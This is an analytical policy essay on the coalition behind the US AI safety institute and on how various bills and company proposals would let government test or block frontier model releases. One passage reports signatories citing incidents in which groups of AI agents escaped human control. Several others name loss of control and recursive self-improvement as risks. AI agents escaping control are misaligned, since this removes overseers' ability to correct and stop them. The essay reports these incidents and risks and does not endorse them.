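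Among the frontier developers, Google's Kent Walker hoped to align responsible AI practices around the world, Meta's Nick Clegg wanted common standards, and Amazon's David Zapolsky wanted to help inform international standards in the interest of Amazon's customers. The collection has no statement from Anthropic or OpenAI. These reasons fit the companies' commercial interests, because a company that sells the same model in many countries saves money if they all accept the same tests. But frontier developers also have the most to lose from licensing or from liability for the models they train, so a wish to head off stricter law is more plausible for them than for the other signatories. The letter and the statements don't show which reason mattered more.

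Most of the other software firms use AI in their products or sell services related to it. Canva told NIST that the consortium's work would help its customers use AI with more confidence. IBM wanted AI that people could trust. The July letter pointed out that firms building on somebody else's model often can't afford to develop their own tests. Free public tests would be useful to them. Trustible, which sells software for managing AI risks, could gain customers if more companies adopted formal standards.

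The signers include several small companies, such as Leela AI and Trustible. The App Association (2024), a trade group that describes its members as small businesses, separately asked Congress for strong NIST funding eleven days before the October letter. This support is evidence against the idea that large developers wanted the institute as a barrier to smaller rivals, at least for an institute whose tests are voluntary. If that had been their aim, some of those rivals should have objected.

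The hardware makers had a simpler interest, because more use of AI means more demand for chips, servers and networks. Of these companies, only AMD, Cisco and Intel have statements in NIST's collection. AMD's president, Victor Peng, said the company had based its responsible AI strategy on NIST's framework, so AMD already had a stake in NIST's approach. The other nine hardware makers and the two investors gave no explanation there. The investors may have expected a growing AI market to raise the value of technology companies they own, but that is a guess.

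The nonprofits mostly gave public-interest reasons, though some had a professional stake in the subject. FAR AI, a research group, told NIST that there was little technical guidance on AI safety and that it hoped to use the institute's findings in its own work, which includes attacking frontier models to find their weaknesses. A group that tests models would welcome better methods whether or not the tests led to regulation.

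### The defense contractors

Lockheed Martin, General Dynamics Information Technology (GDIT) and Palantir build AI into systems for the military and other government customers, but they are not known for training frontier models. Their customers want evidence that the systems are reliable. Public test methods would help the contractors provide that evidence and compare the models they might buy.

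GDIT's interest is the best documented. The company announced that it was joining NIST's AI Safety Consortium to help develop standards for the risks of AI systems. It planned to contribute Luna AI, its tool for assessing language models and analyzing their training data. It had already built AI systems for aviation safety, health-care fraud detection and intelligence work. Intelligence Community News' *GDIT joins NIST's AI Safety Consortium* dates the announcement to 8 November 2024, so GDIT signed the letter before it announced its membership.

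After signing the October letter, GDIT agreed to combine Google's AI and cloud technology with its own products for defense and intelligence agencies (GDIT, 2025). It later became an OpenAI partner, bringing that company's models to federal agencies. These deals came too late to have caused the signature, but they show that GDIT's business needs models that government customers will trust. GDIT also now depends partly on two of the developers whose models the institute tests. It has its own testing tool and could profit from standards that suit the tool, though there is no evidence that it signed for that reason.

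Palantir signed all three letters in 2024. Akash Jain, who runs its US government business, told NIST that AI systems should meet "the highest and most transparent technical and ethical standards". Jain didn't say how this related to anything Palantir sells or why the institute needed a law.

Lockheed Martin has no statement in NIST's collection. Its subsidiary Astris AI sells AI tools to defense manufacturers and to commercial customers with what the Canadian Defence Review calls "high assurance requirements". Such customers need strong proof that a system works before they will use it. Lockheed Martin therefore probably has an interest in trusted tests, but its reason for signing is unknown.

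All three contractors appear on the membership list that NIST updated in October 2026. So do Boeing, Northrop Grumman and RTX, which have similar customers but did not sign the October letter. Northrop Grumman had also told NIST about its own framework for responsible AI. An interest in reliable models therefore can't fully explain who signed. It may also have depended partly on whom the organizers asked.

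The theory that companies back the institute to avoid stricter laws fits the contractors poorly. A contractor that builds on another company's model could gain from a law that made the model's developer pay for defects, because the developer would then carry more of the risk. The contractor would have reason to resist only if the law also covered firms that adapt and install models, or if developers passed the cost on in higher prices.

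### The universities

On 24 September 2024, four weeks before the October letter, the commerce secretary announced that NIST had awarded Carnegie Mellon $6 million for a joint research center on testing and evaluating AI, according to the university. The center was to develop measurements and tools and try them out in fields such as finance, education and transportation.

Carnegie Mellon had already signed letters in April and July, so the timing of the grant is less suspicious than it looks. The money also came from NIST's regular grant program for measurement research, and the center was to support the NIST AI Innovation Lab, which is separate from AISI. The university could receive the grant without Congress authorizing AISI. The connection matters more for the April letter, which asked for a larger NIST research budget, although the university may not have known in April that it would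 get the grant.

There are other reasons why Carnegie Mellon might support the institute. Its researchers had worked with NIST on putting the AI Risk Management Framework into practice, and its Software Engineering Institute runs a Defense Department-funded center that helps the military judge whether AI systems are trustworthy. Ramayya Krishnan, the dean who coordinates the new research center, had told NIST in February that the consortium would be an important resource for researchers. A university with several hundred faculty working on responsible AI has reason to support the institute both because it believes in the institute's purpose and because it has an interest in the budget, and a letter can't show how much each reason mattered.

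Capitol Technology University called joining the consortium "a strategic move" and hoped to help set a standard for responsible AI development. Drexel is also a member, but neither it nor the Center for Human-Compatible AI has a statement in NIST's collection. The consortium lists the center's university, the University of California, Berkeley, as a whole. The center studies how to keep AI systems under human control, so one would expect it to support a safety institute. None of these three has a documented grant comparable to Carnegie Mellon's, so only one of the four cases supports the claim that universities signed for research money.

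### What a signature can prove

A joint letter is good evidence of the minimum its signatories would publicly support. Before October 2024, nobody could be sure that Google and the Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm both wanted a government body to test models before release. The letter put their support on record, and a signatory that later opposed the idea would have had to explain why.

The letters are much better evidence of what the signatories wanted than of why they wanted it. Organizers choose arguments that will persuade Congress, and each signatory can approve the text for a different reason. For example, a developer might want the institute to prevent a licensing law, a campaign group might want it as the first step towards one, and a university might want better measurements. All three can sign the same letter, although the developer and the campaign group can't both be right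 about how the institute will affect licensing.

Missing names are also hard to interpret. The American Civil Liberties Union and Public Citizen signed the April letter on funding but neither letter on authorization. They may have objected to giving the institute a permanent role without regulatory powers, or nobody may have asked them to sign. Elon Musk's xAI did not sign the October letter, but it agreed to let CAISI test its models in 2026.

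A series of letters is more informative than one, because the request and the political situation change and one can see who stays.

### The coalition after 2024

The table covers the joint letters on the institute and its funding, plus the September 2026 letter on binding standards. The last two columns show the frontier developers and the three defense contractors from the October list.

| Date | Main request | Signatories | Frontier developers | Contractors |
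|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2024 | $47.7 million more for NIST | 88 | Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI | Palantir |
| 29 July 2024 | Authorize AISI | 49 | Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Palantir |
| 21 October 2024 | Authorize AISI before the Congress ends | 66 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | GDIT, Lockheed Martin, Palantir |
| 15 May 2025 | $47.7 million more for NIST | 24 | Anthropic | None |
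| 21 April 2026 | More money for NIST and CAISI | 26 | None | None |
| 16 September 2026 | Binding federal standards | 20 organizations and 5 individuals | None | None |

The May 2025 letter (Public Knowledge, 2025) repeated most of the text from April 2024. The organizers dropped the word "regulate" and added a sentence about people who might misuse AI to threaten national security. These changes look like an attempt to suit the Trump administration, which had taken office in January. Anthropic was the only frontier developer to sign, and the trade groups that signed in 2024 did not sign again.

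By 21 April 2026, the signatories based their appeal mainly on American competitiveness and the administration's own AI Action Plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) headed the list, which included SIIA, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the business software company Workday, but no frontier developer. ARI, Carnegie Mellon, Public Knowledge, Leela AI and Trustible had now signed all five letters on the institute and its budget.

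Three frontier developers signed the funding letter in 2024, one in 2025 and none in 2026. This decline fits the prediction that firms trying to head off strict laws lose interest once the threat fades. Leaving out the July and October letters makes the comparison fairer, because those letters asked for authorization.

The developers had clearly stopped signing, but it is less clear that they had lost interest. Two weeks after the April 2026 letter, NIST announced that Google DeepMind and Microsoft had agreed to let CAISI test their models, a bigger commitment than signing a letter. Companies may also have preferred to talk to the new administration privately, or to avoid a coalition that had used the word "safety" with officials who disliked it.

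Trade groups provided most of the industry's public support when four senators reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in February 2026. The bill would authorize CAISI and direct it to develop voluntary standards. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill* quotes supporters from three trade groups (BSA, SIIA and TechNet) and five nonprofits (ARI, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Center for Data Innovation, the Foundation for American Innovation and SeedAI). Senator Young's office circulated a shorter list of five supporters. No developer, contractor or university appears on either list, although the trade groups represent many technology companies.

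The groups endorsed the same bill but may have supported different parts of it. SIIA complained that the UK institute had ten times CAISI's staff and funding. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, liked the idea of exporting American standards. BSA thought that evaluation standards led by the US government would build trust and speed up the use of AI. CCIA, a trade group for computer and communications companies, praised the bill's research, standard-setting and cooperation between industry and government. TechNet's statement mentioned cancer detection, safer travel and small businesses, but not CAISI, standards or testing. The bill also pays for research facilities, prizes and public datasets, so a supporter could want it passed without caring much about the institute.

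Like the 2024 letters, the eight endorsements do not mention liability, licensing or penalties. The Alliance for Secure AI came closest to asking for more, since it wanted Congress to pass the bill and then deal with AI's effects on workers and families.

### The division of September 2026

The first open disagreement was over what the campaign groups would have to accept in return for a stronger institute. On 18 June 2026, more than 100 organizations asked Congress to reject a draft bill that combined new powers for CAISI with preemption of state AI laws. In Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), they called the proposal to let CAISI write audit rules legitimate but refused to give up state laws in exchange. The organizations included Public Citizen, Fight for the Future and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, all of which had signed the April 2024 letter.

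By September, senators were discussing requirements stronger than voluntary tests. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), negotiators were debating a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also override state AI laws. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the senators were divided over how far to go.

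On 16 September, 20 organizations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), and five individuals asked the Senate for three measures they considered the minimum. The government, not the companies, would set mandatory and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI. Developers would be unable to refuse independent audits, and states would remain free to pass stricter laws.

Five of these organizations had signed the October 2024 letter: ARI, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, FAR AI and Public Knowledge. The Future of Life Institute and Public Citizen had signed earlier letters that year. Malo Bourgon signed as an individual. His organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had signed a letter in April 2024.

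ARI had changed its public argument considerably. Carson had praised voluntary standards in 2024, and in February 2026 he still presented the Future of AI Innovation Act as a way to stay ahead in the global AI race. But the September signatories argued that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". They cited whistleblower reports, incidents that summer in which groups of AI agents had escaped human control, and companies' failure to be fully open about what had happened.

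The campaign groups weren't necessarily naive to join the companies in 2024. They had described standards as a prerequisite for governing AI, and an organization can consistently ask for measurements first and binding rules later. The bills had also changed. In October 2024 Congress was considering whether to authorize an institute, so the groups could join the companies without giving up a stricter bill. In September 2026 a duty of care was under negotiation, and the groups had to decide whether to accept a weaker version.

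No company, trade group or university signed the September letter. It accuses leading AI companies of repeatedly breaking the public's trust, so even a developer that favored a strict law would have been unlikely to sign. There was no neutral version for companies to accept or refuse, so the missing signatures don't show whether they opposed binding standards, and evidence of their views has to come from other sources.

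Twelve of the 17 nonprofits on the October 2024 list did not sign in September 2026, so the coalition did not simply split between industry and everyone else. The 12 included the Federation of American Scientists, the Institute for Progress and the Center for Data Innovation. Some may have disagreed with the demands, and others may never have seen the draft.

Even this letter left out liability. It also left out licensing, although mandatory standards would work much like licensing if developers had to prove they met them before releasing a model. Two weeks later, on 29 September, leading AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills.

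## What powers the bills and the companies' own proposals would give the government

The 2024 letters asked Congress to authorize an institute but didn't say what it should be able to make companies do. The institute bills would give the government almost no power over a model's release. Several of the companies' own proposals from 2026 would give it more. Anthropic has asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, although the bill it later drafted would make that power hard to use.

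### The institute bills

The House and Senate each considered an institute bill in 2024. The House version, H.R. 9497, was the AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024. It would have required the head of NIST to set up a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, which could evaluate models and study how to test them. The bill ruled out new enforcement powers and would not have required companies to share data. It authorized $10 million for fiscal 2025 only, and the center's legal basis would have expired after six years.

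H.R. 9497 also protected companies that voluntarily gave NIST information for the center's work. No federal, state, local or tribal agency could use that information to regulate the company that provided it. If the developer in the earlier example had shared test data showing that its model could write an attack on hospital drug pumps, a state regulator couldn't have used the data to impose conditions on the company. The clause doesn't mention private lawsuits.

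A promise like this encourages companies to share information they would otherwise withhold. It also makes supporting the institute less risky for companies, which have less reason to fear that a voluntary test will lead to regulatory action.

The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists 11 endorsers, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Cohere and the trade group ITI, as well as Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Policy. Endorsing a particular bill is better evidence of what a company wants than signing a general letter. The institute these companies supported could not compel them to do anything. However, the bill didn't override any state laws, so in 2024 the companies were willing to support an institute without getting preemption in return.

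The Senate version, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024 (S. 4178), would have kept the name AISI. The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) compares the two bills. Both denied the safety institute's director any enforcement authority. The Senate bill included a voluntary testing program for companies that sell foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other firms use to build products. The program would have tested for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks without human help or contributing to biological weapons.

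Under the Senate bill, only the company and the government institute could see confidential material that the company supplied, except for data stripped of identifying details. The material was also exempt from public disclosure rules. The Future of Life Institute thought this exemption was appropriate while access was voluntary, but wanted an exception letting the government institute share information with the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. The House bill had no confidentiality clause.

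Neither bill would have created a large organization. According to the Future of Life Institute, the House bill allowed up to 15 special staff appointments until 2029, and the Senate bill allowed 30 until 2035. The Senate bill did not specify a funding amount for the institute.

The 2026 bills follow the same approach. The Future of AI Innovation Act, which senators reintroduced in February, still relies on voluntary standards. The House committee's bill of 25 June would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, at least double the 2026 appropriation of up to $10 million. Obernolte withdrew an amendment that would have raised the authorization to $100 million a year.

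The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure and promised to work on it with the sponsors. Obernolte withdrew another amendment, which would have removed a cap on the number of technical experts CAISI could hire. Roll Call's account of the meeting covers money and hiring but no new power over companies.

### An institute in exchange for state laws

Obernolte had already proposed a more ambitious bill. On 4 June 2026, he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft would authorize CAISI and a shared national computing resource for researchers, set safety requirements for frontier models, and track AI's effects on workers.

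The draft would also override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the override as applying to laws on AI development. In return, the largest developers would face audits twice a year, under rules that CAISI would help write. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) lists these developers as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind.

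This would make CAISI more than an adviser, because its rules would affect what companies had to show their auditors. But preemption can begin as soon as a law takes effect, while an agency needs time to hire people and write rules. If CAISI took 18 months to prepare the audit rules, half of the three years would pass before the new audits worked properly. A state that wanted to fill the gap would have to wait or find a subject the preemption didn't cover.

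A company that endorses the whole draft might mainly want CAISI or mainly want relief from state laws. The June committee bill authorizes CAISI without the broader framework, so how hard a company works to pass each bill would help show which it wants more.

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and other members introduced the frontier safety part as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. Baeza Garcia reported that they had drawn it from the June draft. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the duties would depend on the developer's size. Besides the transparency reports and audits, developers would have to make plans for managing risk and report serious incidents. The bill would set uniform national standards and override state laws on frontier AI.

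### The calls for licensing in 2023

Some companies had asked for much stronger federal powers three years earlier. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a new agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences.

Microsoft published a licensing plan the same year, *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) describes it in a comparison of five companies' positions. Under Microsoft's plan, a new regulator would license the release of the most capable models and the data centers that train them. Developers would tell the government about large training runs in advance. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, would have "safety brakes" to disconnect an AI system that misbehaved.

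The industry was not united even then. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* quotes Eric Schmidt, Google's former executive chairman, who thought that nobody in government could get AI oversight right and wanted the existing companies to set reasonable limits. The 2023 proposals show that two of the companies that later supported a voluntary institute had been willing to ask for a much stronger regulator, but not that the whole industry wanted licensing.

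### Meta's early access and Google's industry regulator

Of the five companies in the comparison by Pielemeier and colleagues, Meta wants the least government control over releases. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected reviewing models before release in his essay "The Future Is for Everyone", arguing that the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed by even a month. He proposed that companies instead give the government partly trained models and lend it technical staff during training.

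Unlike a review at the end, this would let officials learn about a dangerous ability while the developer still had time to change course. But a partly trained model may lack abilities the finished one has, and nobody outside the company could stop the release. Meta signed the October 2024 letter, which described pre-deployment testing as part of the institute's work. The two positions are compatible if Meta accepts tests that can't delay a release, though its essay is much less favorable to them than the letter was.

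Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a self-regulatory organization, an industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for the industry under government supervision. It would be called a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. Its board would include independent directors and industry representatives, and a government department, such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy, would supervise the organization. Google based the proposal partly on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers.

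A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model. At first, a model could count as frontier if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a rough measure of computing power. This test could apply until someone wrote a better one based on what models can do.

1. The company publishes its own safety framework, with levels of risk and the precautions it will take at each level.
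2. Once a year, an outside auditor checks whether the company has followed its framework.
3. The company can respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditor finishes the report, which goes to the FARO in confidence.
4. Before releasing a materially new model, the company attests to the FARO that it has followed its framework and applied suitable tests.

Once better standards exist, auditors could examine the models themselves. Until then, an audit could find that a company had fully followed a weak framework. In the hospital example, the developer could truthfully attest that it had followed its procedures, because neither it nor the auditor would know about the flaw.

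It is unclear how much of this would be compulsory. Google compares the FARO to private bodies that impose binding rules on their members, subject to a government agency's veto. But Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, described the audits as "independent, voluntary" when announcing the plan. The agency's veto would presumably apply to the FARO's rules and decisions, and Google doesn't propose that the agency rule on each model. Pielemeier and colleagues also interpret the plan as a certification scheme that gives the government no discretionary power to block releases.

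Unlike CAISI, the FARO could pay market salaries and wouldn't depend on Congress for its budget. That would ease the hiring problem that Obernolte raised in committee, but the companies the FARO supervises would be paying for it.

### OpenAI's compulsory test without a veto

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would strengthen CAISI instead of creating a new organization. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reproduces the blueprint and comments on each clause. OpenAI wants Congress to authorize CAISI, fund it adequately, speed up its hiring and give it access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough capacity, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release.

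Mandatory testing would be a large change, because a developer could no longer refuse the test. The developer would also have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. Under the 2024 Senate bill, testing was voluntary and the company's confidential material stayed with the institute.

Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would recommend changes to a model but would not approve or block its release. A law would set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed the deadline because of a shortage of staff, hardware or time, the developer could release the model without penalty.

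The deadline could let developers release models before CAISI finishes evaluating them. Suppose the law allows 45 days, an evaluation takes 40, and CAISI has enough staff to evaluate two models at once. If three developers submit models on the same day, work on the third can't begin until day 40 and won't finish until day 80. Its developer can release it on day 45, five days into the evaluation. CAISI would be most likely to miss its deadlines when several companies were racing to release new models, which is when outside tests may be most useful.

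Khan therefore argues that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. One remedy would be to give CAISI a limited extension when it misses a deadline, instead of releasing the developer from the requirement. Khan estimates that the Obernolte-Trahan draft implies funding of about $100 million a year, and thinks that even then the main difficulty would be competing with the companies for experts. The House committee's bill would authorize a fifth of that funding.

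OpenAI also wants large developers to hire independent auditors every year and undergo periodic assessments by organizations that CAISI has certified. Hardly any organizations are ready to do this work. Khan points out that the United States has only about five frontier developers, so the government could do the assessments itself. That might be quicker than building a private auditing industry, and the assessors wouldn't depend on the companies for their fees.

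In exchange for these duties, the federal law would override state laws that deal with the same frontier safety risks. OpenAI calls its plan "reverse federalism" because Congress would take over rules that states had tried first. Khan's main worry is that Congress could override state laws immediately, while CAISI might need years to develop tests for some of the risks. These include recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems.

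This plan would give CAISI some real power, since it would force OpenAI to undergo tests and publish unwelcome results. Customers might refuse to buy a model after a bad report. But if OpenAI and CAISI disagreed about whether a model was safe enough, OpenAI would still decide.

### Anthropic's agency that can block a model

Later in June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that the government should be able to "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, a power that OpenAI wanted to withhold. The company's *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the details.

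The framework would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up with $20 million in revenue and a modest research budget would be exempt. This exemption is evidence against the theory that Anthropic wants to burden small rivals with expensive rules.

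Covered developers would test their models for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would review it. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign them at random. It could also license the evaluators or organize a common fund to pay them.

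A government agency could act against a developer in any of four situations:

- The developer has not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not qualified or not independent enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the work properly.
- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

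The agency could fine the developer or forbid it to release further covered models until it had corrected the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model that was already in use. The first three grounds make this power fairly easy to use, because the agency wouldn't have to prove that a model was dangerous. For example, if the developer had given the evaluator only three days with the model, the agency could demand a proper evaluation before the developer's next release.

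Anthropic presents options for the blocking power, some of which would weaken it. One would make the agency sue in court instead of acting directly. Another would prevent the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk unless it was also serving as the official evaluator. If the developer and its evaluator both missed the hospital flaw but government staff found it, the agency couldn't use that finding to block the model. Anthropic adds that lawmakers could begin with a lighter approach and strengthen it later.

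The framework also recommends that Congress override state laws only after passing a rigorous federal system, and only for the functions that system covers. Under the framework, complying with the federal rules should not protect a company from liability under state law.

### The October draft

Anthropic then wrote a bill and circulated it confidentially in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026. The draft kept a government power to block models, but only under certain conditions. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Bloomberg's *Anthropic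 Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) gives the same figures.

The numbers in Anthropic's draft resemble thresholds in California law, which help define the risks that developers must plan for and disclose. The draft would use its numbers to limit when the government could act. For example, the government couldn't block a model because of an expected attack that would kill 40 people and cause $900 million in damage.

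The requirement that the danger be imminent could be harder to meet than the numerical thresholds. An attack on drug pumps across the country might easily injure more than 50 people, so the hospital model could pass that part of the test. But before the release, no attacker has the model, and officials may have no evidence that anyone is planning an attack. A court might accept that the danger would become imminent on the day of release. It might equally demand evidence of a particular threat, which would make the power almost useless for preventing releases.

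Commerce also couldn't block the model on its own and would have to petition a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from the independent evaluator's findings. The court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluator. It would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public, but the draft doesn't require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

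Involving a court makes sense because a government that can ban a model could use that power to punish a company for its politics or help a competitor. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* reported that Anthropic had publicly disagreed with the government's restrictions on the two models. But the draft bill would bar any agency or official from suspending a model outside the new procedure. Depending on how courts interpreted that clause, the bill might take away powers that the government already uses. Hashim argues that the bill could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today.

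Evaluation would also be weaker than in the June framework. Evaluators would register with Commerce and report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but they could certify themselves. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Commerce would have no power to set standards for evaluators or to define an acceptably safe model. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, includes qualification requirements for evaluators.

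The October draft would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, but not laws on child safety or civil rights. In June, Anthropic had said that Congress should not override such state laws without a federal system at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework. The draft did not meet that standard. After safety advocates criticized it, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

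The June framework had listed court enforcement as an option, so the October draft wasn't a complete reversal. But the company chose a weak version of the blocking power and combined it with broad preemption. That choice is more consistent with wanting to head off stricter law than the June framework was. The company may also have feared arbitrary use of government power, or thought a weaker bill was more likely to pass.

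### The September accord and the November statements

The companies' public positions kept changing in the autumn. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Pielemeier and colleagues report that he wanted an international standards body that could slow or pause model releases, and an arms-control treaty with China to slow recursive self-improvement. Altman agreed within hours, according to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the general direction.

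The immediate result was a much weaker accord that the leading developers signed at the White House on 29 September, agreeing to police themselves. It was voluntary, so it gave the government no new power to test or block a model. Eleven weeks after Amodei's essay, Congress had still passed no new law on the subject.

On 30 November, leaders of several companies made stronger requests. Amodei suggested that Congress consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and government power to block training and releases. Evaluators would work inside the AI companies. He also proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to help develop the next one.

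This pause would slow the process by which each model speeds up work on its successor, and give people time to examine the new model before it is used for that work. It would not necessarily delay the new model's public release. If a company needed its latest model to begin developing the next one, and development took 180 days, the pause would lengthen each cycle to between 240 and 270 days. A company that could do most of the work with its older models would lose much less time.

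Amodei argued that only a law could ensure that every company complied, as the theory of escaping a race predicts he would. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic had also voluntarily postponed releases and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. A voluntary delay is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, although a company might also delay a model for technical or commercial reasons.

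Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI systems could exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing the next threshold. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global agreement that humans must always control AI. Hassabis said he looked forward to working with governments, but did not propose giving them any particular power.

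### Who could stop a release

The table is ordered roughly from advice to prohibition. In the first seven rows, the developer still decides whether to release a model, even though OpenAI's plan would make the test compulsory and Google's could include binding rules.

| Proposal | Who decides on a release | Who pays | Who can say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9497 (2024) | The developer | Taxpayers: $10 million for one year | No outside body; the developer can refuse the test |
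| S. 4178 (2024) | The developer | Taxpayers; the bill names no sum for the institute | No outside body; the developer can refuse the test |
| House institute bill (June 2026) | The developer | Taxpayers: up to $20 million a year | The reported terms include no new veto |
| White House accord (September 2026) | The developer | The developer | No outside body |
| Meta | The developer | The developer supplies early models and staff | No outside body |
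| Google | The developer, after attesting to the FARO | The industry | The FARO might enforce binding rules; a government agency could overrule the FARO |
| OpenAI (June 2026) | The developer, after a CAISI evaluation or a missed deadline | Taxpayers for CAISI; developers for audits | No outside body; CAISI only recommends |
| Anthropic's draft bill (October 2026) | The developer, unless a court intervenes | Developers may pay the evaluators | A federal court, if Commerce proves an imminent catastrophic risk |
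| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | The developer, subject to agency review | Developers, the government or a common fund | An agency or a court, depending on the option |
| Amodei (November 2026) | The developer, within limits set by law | The developer bears the cost of the delay | The government, for training as well as release |
| Microsoft (2023) | A licensing body | The developer bears the cost of applying and waiting | The licensing body |

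AI companies no longer all oppose government control over model releases. Anthropic has publicly asked for it since June 2026. Its plan isn't quite licensing, because a developer could release a model unless the government objected. The difference from licensing would be small if the agency reviewed every model promptly and could act on what it found, but very large under the October draft.

OpenAI's position is less clear. Altman proposed licensing in 2023, but the company's June 2026 blueprint rejected any power to approve or block a release. The November statement would make companies prove their safeguards before going further. This would be a form of licensing if a government body judged the proof, but closer to the September accord if the companies judged it themselves.

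Microsoft has supported licensing in the past. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said around the time of the November statements that there was "no path forward without regulation", but that is not a renewed request for licences. Meta still opposes any review that could delay a release, and Google prefers a regulator that the industry pays for and helps to run.

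## How the same firms acted on liability and state safety laws

A company risks little by proposing a federal law that Congress is unlikely to pass soon. Several state legislatures have passed AI laws with penalties, so what companies do in the states is better evidence of what they will accept. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill while supporting a federal institute. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed a disclosure law in Illinois, although in April OpenAI had backed another bill there that would have protected developers from lawsuits over catastrophes.

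### Why companies fear lawsuits more than tests

For a company, a testing agreement mostly means staff time and some delay. Fines for breaking a disclosure law are limited. New York's RAISE Act sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.002 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion. But damages in a lawsuit depend on how much the victims lost. If the flaw in the earlier example let an attacker do $1 billion of damage to hospitals, a court could in principle make the developer pay for all of it.

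A developer negotiates its agreement with CAISI and can withdraw from it, but it can't withdraw from a lawsuit, where a jury with no background in AI may decide whether the developer was careful enough. If the developer loses, other victims will cite the decision.

American courts also let each side demand the other's documents before trial, a process called discovery. The hospital's lawyers could ask for the emails in which engineers discussed the release, and for test results the company never published. CAISI, by contrast, mostly sees what the developer agrees to provide. Even a company that expects to win may settle to keep its documents private.

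A new liability law can also cover harm that happened before it passed, and a company can't reduce that risk by being more careful from now on. The AI LEAD Act, a federal product liability bill, would apply to any lawsuit filed after it passed, whenever the harm occurred, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section*.

Even careful companies worry about damages they can't cap and disclosures they can't control, so opposing liability doesn't show that a company has something to hide. Supporters favor liability because these same risks give developers a stronger reason to look for flaws before release.

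### California's first attempt

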